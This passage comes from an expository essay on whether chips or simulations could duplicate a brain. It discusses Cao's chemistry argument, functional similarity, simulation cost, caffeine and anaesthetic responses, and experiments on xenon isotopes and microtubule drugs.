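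Hogri and colleagues contrast these devices with their own cerebellar chip. A model fitted to recordings can preserve what one animal has learned but cannot learn anything new, which they compare to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Their chip can learn but starts without any earlier learning, as in retrograde amnesia, the loss of existing memories. They add that surgeons would have to make the recordings before the tissue was damaged, when there is seldom a reason to do so. The woman's surgeons would likewise have needed to record her brain under each drug while she still had it.

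### Worms, flies and mice

Models of whole nervous systems have improved quickly, but they vary widely in what they predict. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2023, experimenters at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram was a poor guide to these responses, partly because some neurons influence each other through peptides, small protein-like molecules that travel between cells without a synapse. An emulation that contained every synapse but no peptide signalling would therefore mispredict the effect of stimulating a single cell. A 2024 model that connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body can steer towards food as a worm does, but matching this ordinary behaviour does not show that the model would respond correctly to a drug.

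Predictions about stimulation have been more successful in the fruit fly. The model based on the fly's wiring diagram treats each neuron as a simple integrate-and-fire unit, whose likely neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the modellers activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts. Experimenters then activated or silenced many of the predicted neurons in living flies, and most of the predictions were correct. However, the simulated neurons all have the same membrane properties, which neuromodulators do not alter. The model can therefore represent light that makes a chosen cell fire, but not a drug that changes how readily cells fire.

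The most accurate predictions of neural activity in mice come from a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to reproduce the activity recorded from a particular piece of brain. One digital twin from 2025 was trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It then predicted the responses of thousands of neurons to new videos, and to moving dots and noise patterns unlike anything in its training. It also takes the mouse's pupil size and running speed as inputs, which helps it account for some natural changes in alertness. These predictions cover the effects of what the mouse sees and how alert it is, but not the effects of drugs or direct stimulation of the brain.

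Also in 2025, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a whole mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons do have ion channels, which programmers could change to imitate a drug. But the simulation mainly demonstrated computing power, and it does not reproduce the behaviour of any individual mouse.

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes extending the digital twin's method to the entire brain and body. The emulators would learn from recordings alone, without a wiring diagram or any understanding of the mechanism. If each reading from each brain area counts as one item of data, recording 128 areas in each of 15 rodents 1,000 times a second would produce about 120 trillion items in two years. Mitelut compares this with an estimate of the text used to train GPT-4, but the count overstates how much information the recordings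 contain, because readings a millisecond apart are usually almost the same.

Mitelut argues that such a system need not copy the brain's causal pathways, because behaviour and even conscious states can arise in more than one way. Surgeons who stimulate the brains of awake patients can produce emotions, images and a desire to move. But those brains had all their usual chemistry, so the results show only that an electrode can start a process that something else normally starts. They don't show that the process could run without receptors.

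In Mitelut's equations, the brain's next state depends on its present state and on incoming stimuli. If experimenters recorded the dose of a drug as another stimulus, an emulator might learn the drug's effects, but only from animals that had received it. Two years of recordings from 15 undrugged rodents would contain no examples of those effects.

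## Whether a complete functional duplicate is possible

Recording the rodents on caffeine would fill that gap, and recording them on propofol would fill another. Recordings show an engineer what a brain does under each condition, but they don't guarantee that chips, or anything else very different from neurons, can do the same. Replacement stories usually assume that they can. Pylyshyn stipulated that each chip had the input-output function of the cell it replaced, and the story about the woman's chips includes a similar stipulation. The philosopher Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), doubts that such chips are possible, because a neuron's chemistry does too many jobs at once. Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), thinks that "the same function" has no exact meaning.

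### Cao's argument from chemistry

Cao's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a part has to do limits which materials can do it, and the more jobs it has, the tighter the limits.
2. Neurons affect each other, and themselves, in many ways besides firing spikes.
3. The processes that supply the brain with energy also carry signals, so an engineer can't replace the energy supply and leave the signals alone.
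4. Few materials could therefore do everything a brain does, and those few may have to be much like the brain's own.

A doorstop can be made of wood, brass or rubber because it has one simple job. Fewer materials are suitable for a part with many jobs. Cao illustrates this with a green brain. A substance's colour depends on its chemistry, and there is plausibly no set of substances that together look green and also do everything the brain's own substances do. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate of the brain, even though the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function.

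Neurons do more than fire spikes. They also release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and changes how readily nearby cells fire, whether or not a synapse connects them. Astrocytes, a type of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), adjust how synapses work, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. One branch of a neuron can also produce a small local spike and release neurotransmitter there without the cell body firing. A chip that copied only the spikes in the output fibre would miss all these effects.

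A neuron also changes internally as it works, and Cao counts these changes among its outputs because they affect how it responds later. A chip that sent the right spike now would still have the wrong function if it failed to change as the neuron would have. Cao acknowledges that this may hardly matter in a comparison lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, is the best example of energy supply and signalling sharing the same chemistry. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay that draws heavily on Cao's work, quotes her account of ATP's other roles. Astrocytes use ATP to spread waves of calcium from one to another. Outside the cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, the sleep signal whose effects caffeine blocks. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change a cell's response to the next stimulus in less than a second.

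If the woman's surgeons power her chips with a battery, they therefore remove both the brain's fuel and one of its sleep signals. They could program a number to stand for adenosine, but they would have to work out how fast it should rise, which in a living brain depends partly on how much energy the cells have used. Using a similar molecule instead would cause other problems. Cao notes that neurons already have receptors for guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, and that guanosine's effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

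Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different physical systems could share a psychological property. Cao thinks the brain's chemistry makes this much less likely. She still holds the functionalist view that causal roles determine mental states, but she doubts that anything very different from a brain could fill all those roles.

She disputes the claim that chips could preserve the brain's functional organisation. She takes no position on whether preserving that organisation would guarantee the same conscious experience. Pelczar contrasts her with Block, who thinks biology contributes something to the mind beyond its function, and describes her as holding that consciousness needs biology because nothing else can perform the same functions. That goes further than her paper, which leaves consciousness aside. Her doubts are about duplicating all of a brain's functions together. She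 is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, so a chip that learns to make an anaesthetised rat blink is not evidence against her view.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "this chemistry has many roles" to "little else could fill them". Cao quotes a similar objection from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living systems keep their overall patterns steady while their molecules constantly change, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. A very different material might therefore match a brain at some middle level of description, coarser than molecules. Cao doubts that such descriptions are likely to exist.

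A reader of *Is the mind a program?* objected that fluctuations in ATP might only be a source of error, so a simulation without them would lose nothing. The reply was that there are so many mechanisms of this kind that at least one probably matters. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell an engineer which one to copy. Adenosine is known to matter, because caffeine keeps people awake by blocking its receptors.

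### When is a duplicate good enough?

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind about the importance of biological detail, objects to the phrase "perfect functional duplicate". Suppose a process takes a millisecond longer in the chips than it did in the neurons they replaced. Classical functionalists would have ignored the difference, just as we count Microsoft Word as the same program on a fast computer and a slow one. In a brain, some details of timing clearly matter and others probably don't, but even a change that doesn't matter is a change in what the brain does. Godfrey-Smith concludes that it makes no sense to ask how accurate the timing must be in a perfect duplicate, and that two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree.

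He applies this to the claim in Chalmers's book *Reality+* that a simulation would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. He replies that an extra millisecond does make a difference, though a tiny one, as do a few more ions on one side of a membrane or an arm that rises a millimetre higher than last time.

Unlike the two lamps, two physical brains could never match exactly, because voltages and times vary continuously. Chalmers partly answers this problem in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He argues that each part of a brain probably has only a finite number of states that matter to the other parts, since no biological function could realistically depend on infinite precision. If so, a substitute that rounds finely enough would preserve all the states that matter.

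Engineers can work with similarity by degrees. They can treat two bolts as the same size if both fit the nut, even if a microscope would show differences. Godfrey-Smith's point is a greater problem for the inference from "the chips do exactly what the neurons did" to "so nothing about the mind can have changed". If the chips do only roughly what the neurons did, small differences could add up over billions of replacements: "First a little, then a lot." He grants that this doesn't show that biological details are important, or that a computer couldn't reproduce everything that matters much.

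### How far noise excuses a mismatch

*The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) argued that an artificial copy of our cognitive capacities doesn't need to be exact. Godfrey-Smith quotes Chalmers as saying that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." This is because noise, or random events inside a neuron, makes the neuron's response to the same stimulus vary within a band. If a chip's response falls within that band, the neuron might have responded in the same way, so the chip does as well as the neuron itself can reliably do.

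Godfrey-Smith answers that this comparison covers only single operations. A neuron's own activity and the biological processes around it constantly change the rules it follows, so small differences between the neuron and the chip can compound.

A simple calculation shows when they would. Suppose that each time a living neuron passes on a signal, its timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. The chip that replaces it is equally variable but also 0.1 milliseconds late on average. Nobody could detect this from a single spike. But suppose a signal passes through *n* such chips in turn, with independent random errors, and nothing corrects its timing. Then, in milliseconds:

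average delay = 0.1 × *n*

random spread = √*n*

After 100 steps, the average delay and the random spread are both 10 milliseconds. After 10,000 steps, the average delay is one second, while the random spread is only a tenth of a second. The delay across the whole chain is far larger than its noise, even though each chip stayed well within the noise of the neuron it replaced.

The result changes if the system corrects itself. Suppose each step also removes a tenth of the timing error built up so far. The average delay then levels off at 1 millisecond and the random spread at about 2.3 milliseconds, so the chips stay within the noise however long the chain is. Brains correct themselves in many ways. Neurons adjust their activity when it drifts too high or too low, and someone who reaches too far for a cup sees the mistake and moves their hand back. Chalmers's reply therefore works for processes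 that the brain keeps correcting, but Godfrey-Smith's answer applies where small biases accumulate, perhaps including some slow changes in synapses.

Chalmers could also point out that the woman's own neurons would not follow the same course twice, so an accumulated difference should count against the chips only if it is larger than that natural variation or biased in some direction. The fair test is then whether the neurons might have produced the chips' whole history. This is much stricter than checking one response at a time, but noise does not make it impossible to pass.

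Even though neurons are noisy, a complete duplicate has to respond to drugs, because a drug shifts the range within which a neuron's firing rate varies. Suppose one of the woman's neurons used to fire between 8 and 12 times a second on an ordinary evening, and between 11 and 15 times a second after coffee. A chip that fires 10 times a second whether or not she has had coffee would be within the neuron's range on an ordinary evening but would fire too slowly after coffee.

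### A finer simulation

Alfredo Parra, in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (2025), compares brain simulations to a computer model of a flowing liquid. Such a model can be very accurate without tracking individual atoms, but only under the conditions its designers had in mind. It will not predict what happens if the liquid is heated to an extreme temperature, mixed with a reactive chemical or hit with a beam of electrons. Parra thinks brain simulations have the same limitation, and that only a simulation at the deepest level of physics would be complete.

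The first half of this is right, as shown by the model crab circuits whose behaviour diverged when they were heated. But a modeller who cares about heat can add the effect of temperature on each ion channel, as Rinberg and colleagues did, without simulating atoms. How detailed a simulation must be depends on the conditions it has to cover. The full picture that Parra asks for would include how a brain responds to an electron beam, which no substitute needs to reproduce.

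Mitchell Porter, replying to the essay, makes much the same point about the processes Parra lists, such as the influence of neurons' electric fields on their neighbours. He says that if these processes matter, the simulation only has to be "a little more fine-grained than we used to believe necessary." Porter himself objects to computational theories of mind, but because he thinks computational states are too vague to determine a conscious state. A comment on *Abandoning functionalism* likewise suggests that a functionalist could treat the brain's electromagnetic field as another communication channel.

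Parra answers that "a little more" is a large understatement, and a rough calculation shows how large. The table assumes a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as many as the largest scientific supercomputers. It allows one operation for each quantity at each step, although a real program would need many more.

| What the program tracks | Number of quantities | Steps per simulated second | Computing time per simulated second |
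|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at 1,000 points in each neuron | 9 × 10¹³ | 10⁴ | About 1 second |
| 100 chemical quantities at each synapse | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | About 100 seconds |
| Every atom in the brain | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 160,000 times the age of the universe |

Simulating synaptic chemistry instead of just voltages makes the calculation about a hundred times longer, and going from synaptic chemistry to atoms multiplies that by nearly 10²¹. Parra warns that beyond a certain level of detail, a simulation would take longer than the age of the universe, which is clearly true for atoms.

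A simulation can model how caffeine competes with adenosine without representing individual atoms, because the equations need only concentrations and a few measured constants. Porter's reply therefore works for drugs that act in known ways on known receptors. It works less well for a drug with unknown targets, because nobody can say in advance which extra quantities the simulation should include.

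Parra also doubts that a program could keep up with electromagnetic fields, because they travel at the speed of light and interact in intricate ways. But the field's speed is not an obstacle by itself. Light in a vacuum would cross the width of a head in about half a nanosecond, whereas a neuron's membrane takes a tenth of a millisecond or more to respond. A program can therefore treat the field as instantaneous and add up the effect of every current on every neuron at each step. For the 9 × 10¹³ points in the table, calculating every pair would take almost 10²⁸ operations per step. Standard methods that group distant sources reduce this to a number roughly proportional to the number of points. Including the brain's field would make a simulation considerably slower, but that is not a reason to think a simulation is impossible.

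*Is the mind a program?* says a modeller should look for a "causally closed" level of description, one at which the brain's current state is enough to predict its next state. Spikes alone don't form a closed level, because adenosine affects them. A model that includes adenosine must also include ATP, which depends on astrocytes and blood flow, and so on. The essay concludes that the brain probably has no closed level simple enough to simulate on any conventional computer on Earth.

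Its commenters replied that nothing is perfectly closed. A laptop with a loose wire is not closed at the level of its software, but the software still largely predicts what the laptop does. The modeller can stop adding detail once the remaining detail would change the result by less than the tolerance. One commenter would accept a simulation that differed from him no more than he differs from his usual self when very short of sleep. That tolerance seems generous, and errors within it would hide much of the effect of a cup of coffee.

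### In principle and inside a skull

A process is computable in principle if some program, given enough time and memory, could predict it to any chosen accuracy. The known physics of molecules appears to be computable in this sense, so a simulated brain that responds correctly to simulated caffeine is probably possible in principle. Simulating the brain's response to one cup of coffee might take a century. If the simulated person lived in a simulated room, they would not notice the slowness, because every clock in the room would be slowed equally.

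The woman's brain has to keep up with the real world. Parra gives the example of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. Cao points out that timing is part of what defines a behaviour, and that even if computation is universal in theory, some simulations are physically impossible in the time and space available. Block, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, similarly suggests that some mechanisms may be difficult or impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space", such as the slow spread of neurotransmitters through the fluid between cells.

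A computer inside her skull would have to fit in the space left by the brain, which occupies less than a litre and a half and uses about 20 watts. A supercomputer of the kind assumed in the table fills a hall and uses tens of millions of watts. Even the simulation that tracks only voltages would therefore need about a million times as much power as a brain. The surgeons could leave the computer in a building and connect it to her body by radio, as in Pelczar's version of Blockhead, but she would then depend on the signal. Computers may become far more efficient, but no likely improvement would let them simulate every atom in real time.

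However, chips in a skull don't have to calculate everything. The solid-state neuron that Abu-Hassan and colleagues built uses the chip's own physics to do what a program would have to calculate step by step. Such hardware can be fast and small, but each physical process in it imitates only certain processes in a neuron. If the chip also had to handle a diffusing gas, the engineer would have to either calculate the diffusion or include something that diffuses. The second option makes the chip more like a neuron, as one would expect from Cao's argument.

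### Caffeine in the program and caffeine in the room

Even a perfect simulation of a brain, running at full speed, would not respond to a cup of coffee on the desk beside it. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, uses a forest fire to explain the difference between simulating and duplicating. In a standard model, the forest is a grid of squares, and each square is empty, holds a healthy tree or holds a burning tree. At each step, a burning tree sets light to its neighbours and then disappears. A laptop can run this model by storing numbers for the squares. A group of students can run it with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them by hand according to the rules. The students can also arrange matches so that each burning match itself lights the ones next to it.

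Brinz counts all three as simulations because each follows the mathematics of the model. Only the matches are also a duplicate, because they have the physical properties that the model is about and change through the same causal process, the spread of heat. The candles burn too, but the students control which one burns next. Whether something is a duplicate depends on the model and its margin of error, so a duplicate of a forest doesn't have to match it in every detail.

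A lit match dropped on the chessboard sets the arranged matches on fire, as it would a forest. The same match dropped on the laptop would not set the simulated forest on fire, though it might burn the laptop in a way unrelated to the simulation's rules for trees. Likewise, coffee spilled on a computer running an emulation would do nothing to the simulated receptors that caffeine ought to affect.

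Brinz applies the same test to a large model of the mammalian brain and derives six conditions for a duplicate. They include real voltage spikes, activity that depends on the movement of ions, and synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes. An ordinary computer running the model meets few of them, because a simulated voltage is not a real one. Brinz thinks that existing devices already meet nearly all the conditions between them, but no single device meets them all. Even a device that met all six would not respond to caffeine unless it also had adenosine receptors, which are not among the conditions.

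Harnad (2012) makes a similar point in *The causal topography of cognition*. A simulated furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one. Chalmers agrees about cases of this kind. He calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying is not an invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep the same internal organisation. Digestion is not one either, because metal parts that interacted in the same pattern as a stomach's would break down no food. A computer that copies a system's organisation has the system's invariant properties and only simulates the rest.

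Responding to actual caffeine is clearly like digestion, so Chalmers can accept that the woman's chips ignore coffee without changing his view of minds. He and Harnad disagree about whether thinking and feeling are more like digestion or more like the organisation that a computer can copy. The coffee example alone can't settle that disagreement.

*Questioning Computationalism* describes the same gap for heat. A simulated person who worries about temperature is worrying about the simulated temperature, not the real temperature of the chips, which could destroy both the chips and the person. A reply to the essay points out that in a simulation of every atom, simulated cold would affect simulated cells just as real cold affects real ones, and the person would reach for a simulated blanket. The two claims are compatible because the person responds correctly to temperature if the interface is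 around the simulated room, but doesn't respond to it at all if the interface is around the computer.

### Do sensors meet the objection or concede it?

If the caffeine sensor described earlier were linked to simulated adenosine receptors in the woman's chips, she would respond to real coffee, because caffeine would then be an input instead of an intervention.

This is a concession for anyone who claimed that a network exchanging spikes could replace a brain in every respect, because the network needed both a new input and new internal parts to give that input the right effect. Without a model of adenosine, the chip could not have used the sensor's reading.

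Adding a sensor is much less of a concession for someone who claimed only that a different material could do a neuron's work. A natural receptor is itself a kind of sensor, and the surgeons who made the first set of chips left it out, so adding one repairs the omission. We wouldn't call it a concession to include a light detector in an artificial eye.

While some of her living neurons remain, the chips next to them must produce chemicals as well as sense them. A chip that replaces a neuron that releases acetylcholine needs a supply of real acetylcholine to release. Something must also break the acetylcholine down afterwards, or the living cell that receives it will not be ready for the next signal. Some neurons are joined by channels called gap junctions, through which many kinds of small molecule pass directly from cell to cell, and a chip would have to exchange those too. Most of these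 demands end once no living neurons remain in her brain, although the chips must still communicate with the nerves that connect it to her body.

Surgeons might reasonably decide not to restore every sensitivity. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, asks whether matching inputs and outputs is enough, given that temperature, oxygen and other chemicals affect how neurons work. He suggests reproducing the functions that people consider desirable or healthy, and admits that this could make the patient's mind differ from the original. The woman might want coffee to work again but not want her chips to fail when she is short of oxygen. Her brain would then be an incomplete duplicate because it improved on the original in this respect.

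If she did want a complete match, the surgeons would have to prepare for drugs that nobody has invented yet, because an adenosine receptor responds to any molecule that fits it. A sensor that always responded as the receptor does would need a binding site with very nearly the same shape and pattern of electric charge. The simplest way to build one would probably be to coat part of the chip with real adenosine receptors.

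## Anaesthetics, magnetic stimulation and electric fields as evidence about consciousness

If the surgeons also coated the woman's chips with real GABA-A receptors and wired them up correctly, propofol would stop her talking, as it does anyone else. Some people would think this matters a great deal, reasoning that an anaesthetic removes consciousness by acting on something in the brain, so consciousness probably depends on that thing and a system without it is not conscious. On this view, a woman who keeps talking after an injection of propofol was already unconscious before it.

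### Cutting the power

Unplugging a desktop computer while it adds a column of figures stops the addition, but that doesn't show that electricity is the addition, since a clerk with a pencil can add the same column. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, observes that we don't count a computer's power supply as part of its computation, and suggests treating mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, in much the same way.

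Anaesthetics provide a close parallel. In *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) gave four anaesthetics to mice with a defect in complex I, part of the machinery mitochondria use to release energy. Children with complex I defects can also be unusually sensitive to anaesthetic vapours. Hardly anyone concludes from this that consciousness consists of complex I. But Cao's point about ATP applies here too, because a brain's energy supply also carries signals, so the comparison with a plug is not exact.

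We can settle the matter for the computer by doing the same addition on battery power or on paper. The equivalent test for a brain would be to replace the suspected part with something else that does its job, then see whether consciousness continues. But the woman had that operation, and people who disagree about whether she is conscious afterwards all expect her to behave normally, so her behaviour can't settle their disagreement.

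Özkural asks whether drugs that change experience change the brain's computation or whether the chemical interactions are themselves part of the experience. We can't tell from drug effects alone, because a drug that changes experience usually changes the firing of neurons too. He thinks a simulated brain would probably have experiences, but perhaps with a different "texture".

### What different anaesthetics have in common

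Explanations of anaesthesia usually begin with receptors. Isoflurane, a vapour that patients inhale, strengthens inhibition through GABA-A receptors, as propofol does. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* notes that certain mutations in these receptors weaken isoflurane's effect. But in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020) found that isoflurane still had some effect on receptors with a mutation that makes them insensitive to many anaesthetics.

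Xenon, a gas that barely reacts with anything, works mainly on a different receptor. *Magnetic field effects in biology* describes how it inhibits NMDA receptors by competing with glycine, which these receptors need, along with glutamate, to open.

Drugs that act on different receptors may still disturb the brain in a similar way. Lab Manager's *Study reveals how an anesthesia drug induces unconsciousness* describes experiments in which activity in an awake animal's brain jumped after a sound and then returned to its usual level. Under propofol, the return took longer and longer until the animal lost consciousness. MIT's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* reports the same loss of stability with two other drugs. If anaesthetics share this effect, it suggests that consciousness depends on how a network behaves rather than on any one molecule, and a network of chips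 could have the same kind of stability.

According to an older finding, the Meyer–Overton correlation, the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed. This has encouraged people to look for a single molecular target. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, take the correlation as a hint that most anaesthetics act at one kind of site. It could also mean that each drug has to enter a fatty membrane, or an oily pocket in a protein, to reach its target.

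### Xenon isotopes in mice

Xenon in the air is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same number of electrons and almost identical chemistry but different numbers of neutrons. Two of them, xenon-129 and xenon-131, have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet. If spin changed xenon's strength as an anaesthetic, that would be hard to explain with ordinary chemistry.

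In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so the mice also breathed 0.5 per cent isoflurane. The experimenters turned the mice on their backs and found the xenon concentration at which half of them did not turn back over, called the ED50.

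| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane | Calculated ED50 for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The mice needed almost 50 per cent more of the isotopes with spin, which makes those isotopes about 30 per cent less potent. The figures in the last column were calculated rather than measured, and one of them, 105 per cent xenon, is impossible at normal pressure. In every row the measured figure is about 22 per cent of the calculated one, so if the effects of the two gases simply add, isoflurane provided nearly four-fifths of the anaesthetic effect.

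Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that xenon-129 may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anaesthetic effect. Parra cites the result as possible proof that quantum effects matter at the scale of the whole brain. But the righting reflex is a movement, so the test can't distinguish a mouse that feels nothing from one that can't coordinate its legs.

The same numbers would result if a barrier let through only two-thirds as much of the xenon with spin as of the xenon without it. The mice would then have to breathe 22.5 per cent instead of 15 to get the same amount to the receptor. Wang and Ozturk (2026) propose such a mechanism in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through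 such molecules more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk suggest that a xenon nucleus with spin, through its coupling to the electrons, could also pass more or less easily. Their model reproduces the difference between the isotopes without giving spin any role in consciousness.

Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*. A radical pair is two molecules that each have an unpaired electron, with the spins of the two electrons linked. A nearby magnetic nucleus can change how often the pair reacts in each possible way, and so how much of each product forms. Wang and Ozturk object that such pairs usually need light to form, and that nobody has found any in the pockets where anaesthetics bind.

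Experimenters could test the delivery explanation without animals. Wang and Ozturk suggest measuring whether the isotopes dissolve equally well in oil and inhibit NMDA receptors equally. They also say their own explanation applies only if the mouse result is reproducible. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to quantum theories, also treat the mouse result as unconfirmed.

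*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues lowered the calcium in the brains of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia, and then injected calcium with or without nuclear spin. Both kinds reversed the change equally well. This counts against the theory that linked spins inside calcium phosphate clusters coordinate the release of neurotransmitter. The xenon result could still be right, since xenon and calcium do different things in the brain.

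### Microtubule drugs in rats and mice

Microtubules are stiff protein tubes that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving supplies. In the theory of the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, they are also where consciousness happens. The tubes' building blocks, tubulins, enter a joint quantum state, which collapses after a time *t*:

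*t* = *ħ*/*E*_G

*ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*, and *E*_G is the gravitational energy of the separation between the alternatives in the quantum state. Each collapse is, or brings about, a moment of experience. More tubulins mean a larger *E*_G and a faster collapse. According to Ma and Wang, the theory originally set *t* at 25 milliseconds, which required about 20 billion tubulins, and a value considered later, 10⁻⁷ seconds, would require about 10¹⁵.

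The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that warm surroundings would destroy such a state within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Defenders of the theory reject the distance he used. Ma and Wang report quantum-optical states lasting around 10⁻⁸ seconds in microtubules, but mostly outside living brains. Isoflurane shortens the distance that energy travels along isolated microtubules, but this does not show that the drug causes unconsciousness in this way.

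Orch OR predicts that a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues tested this in eight male rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain. Before and after a dose of epothilone B, they repeatedly put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex. The people timing the rats didn't know which injection each had received. After epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex (*p* = 0.0016), and seven of the eight were slower.

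The weak point is that the rats always received epothilone after the control sessions, by which time they could have become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance contributed at most about 40 seconds, and say that even this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But leaving out eight outlying sessions shrinks the delay to between 13 and 43 seconds. Also, four rats that never received epothilone slowed by 4.5 seconds a day in their second series of sessions, which over 16 days would add up to 72 seconds, the whole effect. However, those rats tended to get faster when their sessions were exactly two days apart. A second group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have shown how much of the delay was due to tolerance.

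The experiment in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) included control groups that received only saline, one for epothilone D and morphine and another for paclitaxel and vinblastine. The experimenters treated the mice for two to five weeks, then raised the isoflurane in steps and found the concentration at which half of them lost the reflex.

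| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed | With saline instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Indirect changes | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug given to the rats, made the mice easier to anaesthetise, which is the opposite of what Orch OR predicts. Vinblastine has the opposite effect on microtubules, yet it also made the mice easier to anaesthetise, by almost the same amount. Only paclitaxel had the predicted effect, and that effect was small, perhaps because little of the drug reaches the brain.

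Ma and Wang nevertheless write that this experiment in mice broadly replicated the one in rats. In *Conscious active inference II* (2025), Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, calls it a dramatic confirmation. The mouse results confirm that drugs acting on microtubules can alter sensitivity to isoflurane, but not that stabilising microtubules delays anaesthesia. The experiments also differed in species, doses and lengths of treatment, so both results may be correct, but together they are poor support for the theory.

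Even a clean replication in rats would add only modest support, because the result has other possible explanations. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, for example, so a drug that changes them might change how neurons signal. Suppose someone gives Orch OR a 5 per cent chance of being true. They think a delay would be 80 per cent likely if it is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false. After seeing the delay, they should raise their estimate to:

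(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.095

That is still less than 10 per cent. An experiment would move the estimate much further only if its result were very unlikely under the rival explanations.

### A route from physics to belief

Derek Shiller, commenting on Parra's essay, raised a problem that better experiments on mice wouldn't solve. People believe and say that they are conscious, and beliefs and speech involve large-scale brain activity. If facts about consciousness are facts about quantum states, and our beliefs about consciousness respond to those facts, then quantum states must influence that activity in a very specific way. Shiller sees no obvious mechanism for this. Without one, we would believe that we are conscious whether or not we were, which he finds deeply unintuitive.

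Parra replied that the mechanism may well be hard to find because fundamental physics is so complicated, and that quantum entanglement might explain how the contents of an experience are bound together. He also thinks that anything truly real must exist at the deepest level of physics, but this doesn't provide a mechanism. Entanglement might explain why an experience is unified, but a mechanism would also have to explain how that unity causes someone to say "my experience is unified".

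The xenon result would provide one kind of route, since it would mean that nuclear spin can affect whether a mouse gets to its feet. But a magnet held against a hard disk can also change what a computer prints without the printout being about the magnet. Shiller is asking for an influence that makes people report pain when they are in pain and colour when they see colour. Orch OR's defenders propose vibrations in microtubules as a candidate, and Khan and colleagues cite experiments on cultured neurons in which these vibrations appeared to regulate firing. Ma and Wang think that independent groups still need to establish whether this happens in an intact brain.

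### The perturbational complexity index

Another approach is to study how a whole brain responds to a disturbance, without first deciding which molecule matters. The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) measures the complexity of a brain's response to a TMS pulse. Doctors want this measure because some patients with brain injuries may be conscious but unable to hear instructions or move. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that TMS bypasses the senses and muscles and doesn't require the patient to perform a task.

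*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the procedure that Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (the EEG) for 300 milliseconds after each pulse. A computer works out which parts of the cortex the signals came from. It then fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse caused a statistically significant response and 0 elsewhere. Finally, it measures how far the table can be compressed.

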